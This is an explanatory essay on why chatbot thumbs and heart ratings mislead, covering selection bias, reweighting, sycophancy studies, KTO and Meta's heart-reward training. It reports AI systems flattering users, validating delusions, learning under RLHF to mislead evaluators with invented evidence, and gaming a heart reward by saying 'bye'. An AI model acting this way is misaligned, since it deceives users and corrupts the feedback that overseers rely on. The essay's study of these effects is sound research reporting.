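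A biased measure can still put chatbots in the correct order, as the approval rate does in the worked example when click habits are fixed. This is the best argument for using thumbs to compare chatbots, but it is only partly right, because the bias can change. The Delphi-Facebook survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, with an error that grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Bradley and colleagues note that this could happen even if nobody's willingness to respond had changed, because the link between responding and being vaccinated could strengthen as more people got the vaccine. With chatbots, a new version can also change people's willingness to click.

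### Weighting ratings by click probability

An analyst can try to compensate for missing ratings by giving more weight to the kinds that users are less likely to leave. The standard method weights each rating by 1 divided by the probability of receiving it. With the true click rates from the example, each thumbs-up counts as 1 / 0.004 = 250 answers and each thumbs-down as 1 / 0.012, or about 83. The 2,800 thumbs-ups then represent 700,000 answers and the 3,600 thumbs-downs represent 300,000, which recovers the true figure of 70%.

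*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to recommender systems, where people mostly rate films they expected to like. One test compared two sets of predicted film ratings whose true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. When estimated only from the ratings that users would have chosen to give, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked better. Weighting those ratings using the known probabilities that users would give them produced estimates that matched the true errors to three decimal places.

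The method requires every answer to have some chance of being rated, since no weight can make up for users who never rate anything. Its estimates are also less stable when some answers are very unlikely to be rated. If a certain kind of user rates one in 10,000 answers, each of those ratings counts as 10,000 answers, and a few of them can change the result substantially.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities, and errors in the estimates carry over into the result. If the analyst in the example believed that satisfied users click 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 1%, the weighted approval rate would be about 61%. This is closer to the true rate than 43.75%, but still 9 points too low.

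A company can easily estimate how likely an answer is to get feedback if that likelihood depends on things the company records. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give the example of users who copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. If factual questions get three times as many clicks per answer as casual conversation, the company can see this in its logs and give each of those clicks a third of the weight.

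It can't do the same for satisfaction. To calculate how often satisfied users click, it would have to divide the thumbs-ups by the number of satisfied users, which is the number it is trying to find. It can measure only the overall click rate of 0.64%. If it uses that rate for both thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, every rating gets the same weight and the approval rate stays at 43.75%. Splitting the data by topic or country doesn't help if satisfied and dissatisfied users still click at different rates within each group.

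The same clicks are consistent with almost any level of quality. Each row of this table would produce exactly 2,800 thumbs-ups and 3,600 thumbs-downs from a million answers:

| True satisfaction | Click rate of satisfied users | Click rate of dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4% | 0.45% |
| 43.75% | 0.64% | 0.64% |
| 70% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.31% | 3.6% |

Choosing between the rows requires information from outside the clicks. Schnabel and colleagues show that a small random sample of ratings can provide it, as a later section discusses. In their test on Yahoo song ratings, weights based partly on such a sample cut the squared error of predictions from 1.89 to 0.99. On coat ratings, where the weights were based only on recorded traits such as age and gender, the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. The two datasets differ in many ways, so this comparison only suggests that the random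 sample helps more. Later work such as *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) also uses a few random ratings to correct the weights.

In simulations by Yildiz and colleagues, one regression method removed nearly all of the 7-point bias on average when the researchers could observe everything that influenced both satisfaction and responding. But its estimates varied so much that in a single experiment they were typically still off by 6 points. When the researchers had only imperfect measures of those influences, the typical error rose to 10 points, which is worse than making no correction.

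Another option is to assume how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this for chatbots at Cisco. They took 20,000 chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, counted 62.5% of them as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when an answer was bad. The uncorrected approval rate was 26%, and weighting by the click rate for each topic raised it only to 38%. A model that also assumed typical click rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users estimated 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%.

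The model's results depended heavily on its assumptions. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that satisfied users click about 7% of the time, exactly the middle of the range used in the simulation. When they simulated users whose satisfaction had no effect on clicking, their model was off by 12.5 points and simple weighting by only 0.2.

They argue that any company can read the necessary facts off its own dashboard, including how much more common thumbs-downs are than thumbs-ups. But the correction depends on how much more likely dissatisfied users are to click than satisfied users. In the worked example, they are three times as likely to click, while the dashboard shows 3,600 thumbs-downs to 2,800 thumbs-ups, a ratio of about 1.3. An analyst who used the dashboard's ratio instead would always get an estimate of 50%, whatever the true quality, because the correction would make the two counts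 equal.

### Choosing the denominator

A company can divide the number of thumbs-ups by the number of all answers instead of by the number of rated answers. Every answer then has a value, because an answer without a thumbs-up counts as zero. The result also no longer depends on how often dissatisfied users click thumbs-down.

Good evidence for this approach comes from eBay, where buyers can rate sellers after a purchase. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that the average seller had 99.3% positive ratings, which made good and bad sellers hard to tell apart. When they divided positive ratings by all transactions instead, the average fell to 64%. For example, two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative both score 99% on the usual measure. If one made 120 sales and the other 150, they score 82.5% and 66% on the new measure.

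Buyers were more likely to shop on eBay again after dealing with sellers who scored higher on the new measure. Nosko and Tadelis then ran an experiment in which eBay's search results favored such sellers for a random group of buyers, and those buyers also returned more often.

The measure worked because a missing rating on eBay tends to indicate a dissatisfied buyer. Some sellers harassed buyers who left negative ratings, so unhappy buyers had a reason not to leave one. Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, likewise found that eBay traders were more likely to leave feedback when satisfied than when dissatisfied. About 65% of buyers left a rating, so a missing one was also unusual enough to be informative. In contrast, almost all chatbot users leave no rating, including many who are satisfied, and they don't risk retaliation from the chatbot for a thumbs-down.

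For a chatbot, then, thumbs-ups per answer can't be used to estimate the share of satisfied users. In the worked example, the estimate would be 0.28%. Thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs per answer could still help compare versions. The table adds another invented version, whose polite apologies for its mistakes lead dissatisfied users to click 0.8% of the time instead of 1.2%.

| Version | True satisfaction | Approval rate | Thumbs-ups per 1,000 answers | Thumbs-downs per 1,000 answers |
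|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 43.75% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Better answers | 75% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Warmer tone | 70% | 53.8% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nicer apologies | 70% | 53.8% | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Thumbs-ups per answer correctly show no change for the version with nicer apologies, but they make the warm tone look like a 50% improvement. Thumbs-downs per answer correctly show no change for the warm tone, but they make the nicer apologies look like an improvement. The approval rate is misleading for both versions and gives them the same score, even though one got more thumbs-ups and the other got fewer thumbs-downs. A company that tracks the two counts separately can at least see which of these changes raised approval, and read some of the rated answers to find out why.

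## Why immediate approval favors agreeable answers

If every user rated every answer, the approval rate would accurately reflect what users thought on average, but it would still favor answers that agree with them. Users who can't check an answer, and who rate it before its consequences appear, judge it by whether it sounds right, and an answer that matches what they already believe usually does. Many people also like to hear that they are right.

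### Mistaken approval and preferred validation

A user gave a thumbs-up to a reply that called the sales forecast in their business plan realistic. If the forecast was far too high, the rating could reflect either mistaken approval or preferred validation. In mistaken approval, the user wanted an honest, accurate opinion, thought the reply was one, and would withdraw the thumbs-up on learning the truth. In preferred validation, the user wanted encouragement and got it, so learning the truth wouldn't change the rating.

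A company would have to address these two problems differently. Giving users sources they can check, or more time before they rate, should reduce mistaken approval, and asking for a second rating weeks later could catch errors that only show up in practice. None of this would help much with users who know that a chatbot is flattering them and like it. Agreement isn't always a fault, either, since praise for the forecast was accurate if the forecast was sound.

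Mistaken approval can make a chatbot look more accurate than it is. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that users approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they approve. If everyone rates, then

$$\text{approval rate} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and users approve 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 78.5%. Now suppose a new version is no more accurate but makes its mistakes sound more convincing, so that users approve 60% of them. Approval rises to 84.5%. Approval would also have risen to 84.5% if the mistakes had stayed as easy to spot and accuracy had improved to about 81%, so the company can't tell from the ratings which of these happened.

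### Raters who can't check the answer

To study errors of knowledge separately, researchers need raters who have nothing to gain from the flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, imagined a user who stated it and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, chose between a reply that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. The agreement didn't flatter the crowdworkers because the belief was someone else's.

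Five people judged each pair of replies, and they tended to prefer the one that corrected the misconception. They did so less reliably for harder misconceptions, the ones that the chatbot Claude 2 had rated as more likely to be true. So people with no stake in a false claim sometimes picked the reply that supported it, presumably because they couldn't tell it was false.

The false replies were more persuasive than ordinary chatbot mistakes, because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher in 45% of cases.

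In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes this problem worse. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

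After the models were trained, evaluators approved their work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although it was barely more correct than before. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved also rose. For questions about passages, it rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another, which the researchers had trained on public votes between chatbots. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

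Later work has cast serious doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect, because they made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the increases Wen and colleagues measured are no longer good evidence of the effect's size.

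The criticism seems to apply less to the error rates from before this training. On the passages, evaluators approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The model got these questions wrong both before and after training, so they were probably harder than average. Still, the evaluators were experienced readers who earned a bonus for being right. A chatbot user who skims an answer before rating it gets no bonus and often spends much less than three minutes.

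### Which of two answers people prefer

To find out whether people also reward agreement as such, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

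$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here *φ_i* is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight *α_i* measures how strongly raters favor that feature, and *σ* converts the total into a probability, as it did for the reward model's scores. This model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

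No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness, so these data don't show that people generally choose flattery over truth. Users are often right, so if GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognize a true answer, part of the apparent reward for agreement may have been a reward for accuracy.

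The paper also documented sycophancy in five chatbots of the time. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user expressed doubt about its answer. Human approval can't be the only cause, because the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Companies have since replaced these models, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next but has not disappeared.

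Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, revisited the question in a way that separates justified from unjustified agreement. They used a language model to judge whether each claim a user made was valid and how far each answer went along with it. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. The researchers then compared three collections of human choices:

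- HH-RLHF is the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. Its crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves.
- Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter their own prompts and vote between answers, usually from two different models.
- Community Alignment contains the choices of annotators in five countries, and its creators designed it to study differences in values.

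The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

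Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference also comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these findings undermine the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

For thumbs ratings, though, Chatbot Arena is the most relevant of the three, because its voters are real users judging answers to their own prompts. When these users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, they favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. This number is uncertain, since a category needed only a little over 100 comparisons to appear in the table, and the competing models may have differed in other ways. But Arena users' preference for agreeable answers grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended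 on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did. Among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were only playing the part of the user, the preference fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually can't look up who was right, and has a strong interest in the answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on this situation with 2,405 people in the United States.

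In the first two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had decided that the poster was in the wrong in each dispute, but the participants didn't know this. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their imagined actions. In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was set up to be sycophantic for some participants and non-sycophantic for the rest.

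Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the scores were with the sycophantic replies.

| Outcome | First experiment (imagined) | Second experiment (imagined) | Third experiment (live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
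| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. After reading them, they also felt less need to apologize or change their behavior. In messages to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

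The first experiment also compared a warm, human-like tone with a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to the quality ratings, so a friendlier manner doesn't explain the higher scores. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it higher, but the sycophantic replies swayed people just as much when they believed an AI had written them.

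Participants may have approved of the sycophantic replies because they mistook agreement for impartial judgment or because they liked being validated, and the results fit both explanations. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests the first. In the second experiment, the replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. But people also enjoy thinking well of themselves, and Cheng and colleagues expected this to make them seek out a chatbot that helps them do so. Asking participants for a second rating after they had learned what the forum decided could have separated the two explanations.

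Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with replies that disapproved of the participant, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism. They found it hard to include a neutral reply, because people often read neutrality as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflict, so a chatbot that took the participant's side may sometimes have been correct.

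The higher chance of returning was also participants' own prediction, and the experiments didn't track whether they came back. Still, the sycophantic replies resembled what people could get from real products. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on forum posts in which other members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

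### How users rated conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude that Anthropic released in January 2026, has the advantage of using thumbs ratings from real users. It examines disempowerment, by which the researchers mean that a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs (reality distortion), with value judgments that aren't really their own (value judgment distortion), or acting against their own values (action distortion). Transcripts rarely show what happened to the user afterward, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion.

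A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations where these distortions were hardly relevant, such as routine coding. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe reality distortion potential. The potential was also severe when a user systematically left moral questions to Claude (value judgments) or handed over many decisions in different parts of life (actions).

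The researchers compared these ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test, because the analysis of thumbs used the line between "mild" and "moderate" as its cutoff, and those ratings are only one level apart.

Of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. Reality distortion most often took the form of sycophantic validation. For example, some users who believed someone was persecuting them got replies such as "CONFIRMED".

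#### Thumbs for each kind of distortion

The researchers applied the same classification to the rated conversations, 79.8% of which got a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this was true for each of the three kinds. They considered adjusting for topic but found the pattern in every area they looked at.

They then looked at "actualized" cases, where something in the transcript suggested that the distortion had really happened:

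| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgment | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Anthropic says that users tend to rate such conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them. Much of this pattern comes from the researchers' definitions, so it is weak evidence that people like the advice until they try it. A conversation counted as actualized action distortion only if it showed that the user had acted because of Claude and either regretted it or felt that the action hadn't reflected their own judgment. The rule for value judgments also required regret or discomfort. Someone who sent a message that Claude had drafted and was happy with the result wouldn't be in this group.

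A user could qualify for the reality distortion category just by saying that Claude had convinced them of a claim, if that claim was false. People who write "you've opened my eyes" are likely to leave a thumbs-up. So the table shows that regretful users give low ratings and convinced users give high ones, but it can't show how the average person rates advice after following it.

The high rating for actualized reality distortion, where the classifier judged that users had come to believe something false, is still the clearest example of mistaken approval in real thumbs data. Most of the users who seemed to have acted on such beliefs expressed no regret. A later rating would help only if users had discovered the error by then.

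#### Other explanations for the high ratings

All of these ratings come from self-selected users, and the study can't show how they would have rated a more cautious answer. People who come for reassurance may rate any answer generously, in which case their thumbs-ups don't show that they prefer distortion.

Timing could account for a little of the difference. The share of thumbs-ups rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with potential for distortion also became more common, especially from about June 2025. More of the flagged conversations therefore come from months when ratings were high, while the baseline covers the whole period. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June on as before, this alone would raise their expected approval rate by about one percentage point.

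*Who's in Charge?* also raises the possibility that people have a robust desire to defer. Many users asked Claude "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the reply with little resistance. Someone who asks a chatbot to decide for them isn't necessarily looking for agreement, and may understand well what they are getting. The researchers don't consider deference harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to hand authority to others. A thumbs-up from such a user may accurately reflect what they wanted. Whether it also indicates quality depends on whether the company is trying to give people what they want or what is good for them.

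Finally, the researchers tested whether a reward model also favors disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to select among them. Increasing the number of responses to select from had little effect on how often the selected one was disempowering. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, therefore did not discourage disempowering answers, but it also did not favor them as clearly as users' ratings would suggest.

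### When flattery lowers trust

Flattery can also put people off. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), participants did a three-part task and could use a chatbot to answer the questions. In the group with standard ChatGPT, 47 people used the chatbot and followed its answers in all three parts, compared with 29 in the group whose chatbot gave sycophantic answers. Reported trust in language models rose over the course of the task in the first group and fell in the second.

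This seems to contradict what Cheng and colleagues found, but the conditions were different. Participants in *Flattering to Deceive* had questions to answer, so a chatbot that put agreement ahead of accuracy got in their way. Those in the experiments on conflicts asked about their own behavior and weren't going to learn a correct answer before they rated the reply. The comparisons differed too. *Flattering to Deceive* compared flattery with ordinary ChatGPT, which is presumably more pleasant than a chatbot that takes the other person's side. Because these differences occurred together, the results can't show which mattered most.

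Other evidence suggests that people's ability to recognize a mistake matters a good deal. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions usually chose the correction, but were least reliable when the error was hard to spot. Personal involvement probably matters too, since Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims, while Chatbot Arena's users clearly preferred the more agreeable one.

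If so, thumbs ratings should measure quality better for some of a chatbot's answers than for others. A programmer can run the suggested code before rating it and has little reason to want praise for code that crashes. Someone who asks whether they owe their sister an apology can't test the answer in the same way, and may already hope the answer is no.

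## Training a model on users' ratings

A thumbs-up for a flattering answer can mislead a company that only counts ratings. If the company also trains its model on ratings, that thumbs-up makes the model slightly more likely to flatter other users.

Because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, developers either train a classifier to predict clicks and use its prediction as the reward, or train the chatbot directly on answers labeled good or bad. Meta has tried click prediction in its own products, and two of its papers describe in unusual detail what went wrong.

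### Predicting the click

The classifier reads a conversation and an answer and produces a score, *u*. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give the usual formula for the error that training tries to shrink, known as cross-entropy:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big]$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the answer, and *s* is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. The function *σ* turns the score into a probability, as it did for pairs of answers. Only one of the two terms counts for any given answer. If the classifier predicts a 30% chance of a click, the loss is 1.20 if the user clicks and 0.36 if not. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of similar answers that got a click.

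Training a model on ratings of single answers, instead of comparisons between two, seems to make it only slightly less accurate at predicting which answer people prefer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers. They kept one answer from each pair at random and labeled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A classifier trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a reward model trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

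But real clicks are harder to learn from than these labels. Every answer in the experiment had a label, about half the labels were positive, and the people who gave them had seen both answers. In a live product, users leave nearly every answer unrated, and a click at the end of a long chat may be about something the chatbot wrote five messages earlier.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) skips the classifier. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, apply this idea to a chatbot's answers. Training starts with two copies of the chatbot. One copy, *π_θ*, changes during training, while the other, *π_ref*, stays frozen. The loss is an average over labeled answers:

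$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

- The implied reward, *r*, measures how much more likely the changing copy is than the frozen one to write this answer. It is 0 if they are equally likely to write it, and about 3 if the changing copy is 20 times as likely.
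- The reference point, *z₀*, is the average of *r* over the answers that the changing copy would itself write. It measures how far that copy has drifted overall.
- The value, *v*, is high when a good answer has become more likely relative to the reference point, or a bad one less likely.
- The setting *β* controls how quickly this value levels off.
- The weights *λ_D* and *λ_U* set how much good and bad answers count. In the loss, *λ_y* is whichever of them applies, and it only keeps the result from going below zero.

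Suppose both weights are 1, *β* is 0.5, *z₀* is 1 and *r* is 3. If the answer has a thumbs-up, its value is 0.73 and its loss is 0.27. If it has a thumbs-down, its value is 0.27 and its loss is 0.73, so training will tend to make the answer less likely.

If the chatbot raised *r* for one good answer by changing how it writes everything, the reference point *z₀* would rise too and the loss would barely fall. To lower the loss further, the chatbot has to learn what was good about that answer in particular. Calculating *z₀* exactly would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging *r* over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero.

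In its developers' tests, KTO performed well against Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. On one dataset, KTO beat DPO even when it was given only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it also beat DPO after the developers discarded up to 90% of the good answers.

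They recommend handling a shortage of good answers by weighting answers so that the good ones together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, each good answer gets 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one.

These tests used research datasets, most of which were originally comparisons, but developers can easily put thumbs ratings in the same format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a manual for practitioners, lists thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from live traffic among the labels that can be used for KTO.

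The recommended weights correct for the numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, but not for who leaves them. For the earlier example chatbot, with 2,800 thumbs-ups and 3,600 thumbs-downs, each thumbs-up would get 1.3 to 1.9 times the weight of a thumbs-down. The weights would be the same whether 20% or 90% of all the answers had satisfied their users, since either percentage could produce those ratings.

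KTO also tends to ignore labels that are hard to fit, because the value levels off at both ends and an answer whose *r* is far from the reference point hardly affects training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mistaken labels, such as an accidental click, but warn that a model could also fail to learn from examples that are difficult and important. When labels conflict, KTO with equal weights favors the majority. With thumbs ratings, this is the majority of clicks, so a few people who rate constantly can outvote everyone else.

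### Counting an unrated answer as a failure

Both methods need bad examples as well as good ones. A company with plenty of thumbs-downs can use those, but one that has only hearts or thumbs-ups may be tempted to label every other answer as bad. Contextual AI encouraged something similar in its blog post announcing KTO, where it suggested that businesses mark a customer conversation as desirable if it led to a sale and undesirable if it didn't.

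In the example above, this rule would label 2,800 answers good and 997,200 bad. About 70% of the "bad" answers would have satisfied the user.

A classifier trained on these labels could still rank answers correctly. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on learning from clicks and copies, describe the probability of a positive click as the probability that a user likes the answer multiplied by the probability that a satisfied user clicks. The classifier learns to predict this product. If satisfied users were equally likely to click on every kind of answer, all its estimates of satisfaction would be too low by the same factor, and the best answer would still get the highest score.

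Treating unrated answers as negatives assumes that satisfied users are equally likely to click thumbs-up on any kind of answer. If they aren't, the classifier will rank answers wrongly, and the same problem distorts approval rates. Suppose everyone likes both a warm goodbye and a correct train time, but 0.2% of users give the goodbye a thumbs-up and 0.1% give one to the train time. The classifier will learn to score the goodbye twice as high.

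Wang and colleagues used simulations to measure the harm from counting unrated answers as negative. They took three datasets with known labels, hid many of the positive labels and trained a classifier that treated every example without a visible positive label as negative. It explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 31%, 52% and 79% for a method that estimated which unrated answers people had liked.

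The gap grew as clicks became rarer. On one dataset, it was about 10 percentage points when 90% of satisfied users clicked and about 65 when only 10% did. Real response rates are far below 10%. The improved method is guaranteed to be unbiased only if its estimates of who liked what are correct, which a company can't verify from clicks alone.

### Meta trains a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a message to give it a Love reaction, a heart emoji. They do this for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues used these reactions to train the chatbot.

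Han and colleagues had also considered thumbs ratings. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. For thumbs-ups the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-downs they were 7% lower. Han and colleagues also found hearts easy to interpret as positive, and although users rarely gave them, Meta had enough to train on.

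The researchers then trained the classifier on one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. An ordinary sample of a million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers raised the share of positive examples to 10%. This gave the classifier more hearts to learn from, but made them look about 100 times as common as they are.

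On newer conversations, the classifier had an 85% chance of scoring a random message that got a heart higher than a random one that didn't.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for roughly 10,000 steps. At each step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the model learned from it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The Love reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

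Each reward applied only to its own set of prompts. The Love reward's prompts came from real users, and no other reward could penalize a charming but unhelpful answer to those prompts.

Finally, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
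| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Love reactions per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised the number of hearts from 1,000 to 1,280 per million answers. The other 998,720 answers got none, and we can't tell from hearts alone whether their readers were better off.

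Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so only the difference between two scores has a clear meaning. If the scores follow the usual formula for paired comparisons, a gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure would be about 52%. By this measure, the chatbot became somewhat less helpful but not useless.

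#### One user, many prompts

The significance test for these results treats every prompt as an independent trial. But Meta assigned versions by user, and one user can send dozens of prompts. Someone who likes sending hearts may send several, as BlenderBot's users tended to do with thumbs, so a million prompts provide less information than a million separate people would.

This matters most for the moderate version. Its 9.7% gain has a reported p-value of 0.034 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. If the variance were 17% larger than the test assumes, the gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of about 0.02 between the same person's reactions would be enough to cause that. The 28% gain would stay significant unless the variance were about nine times as large as the test assumes.

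### The chatbot that kept saying goodbye

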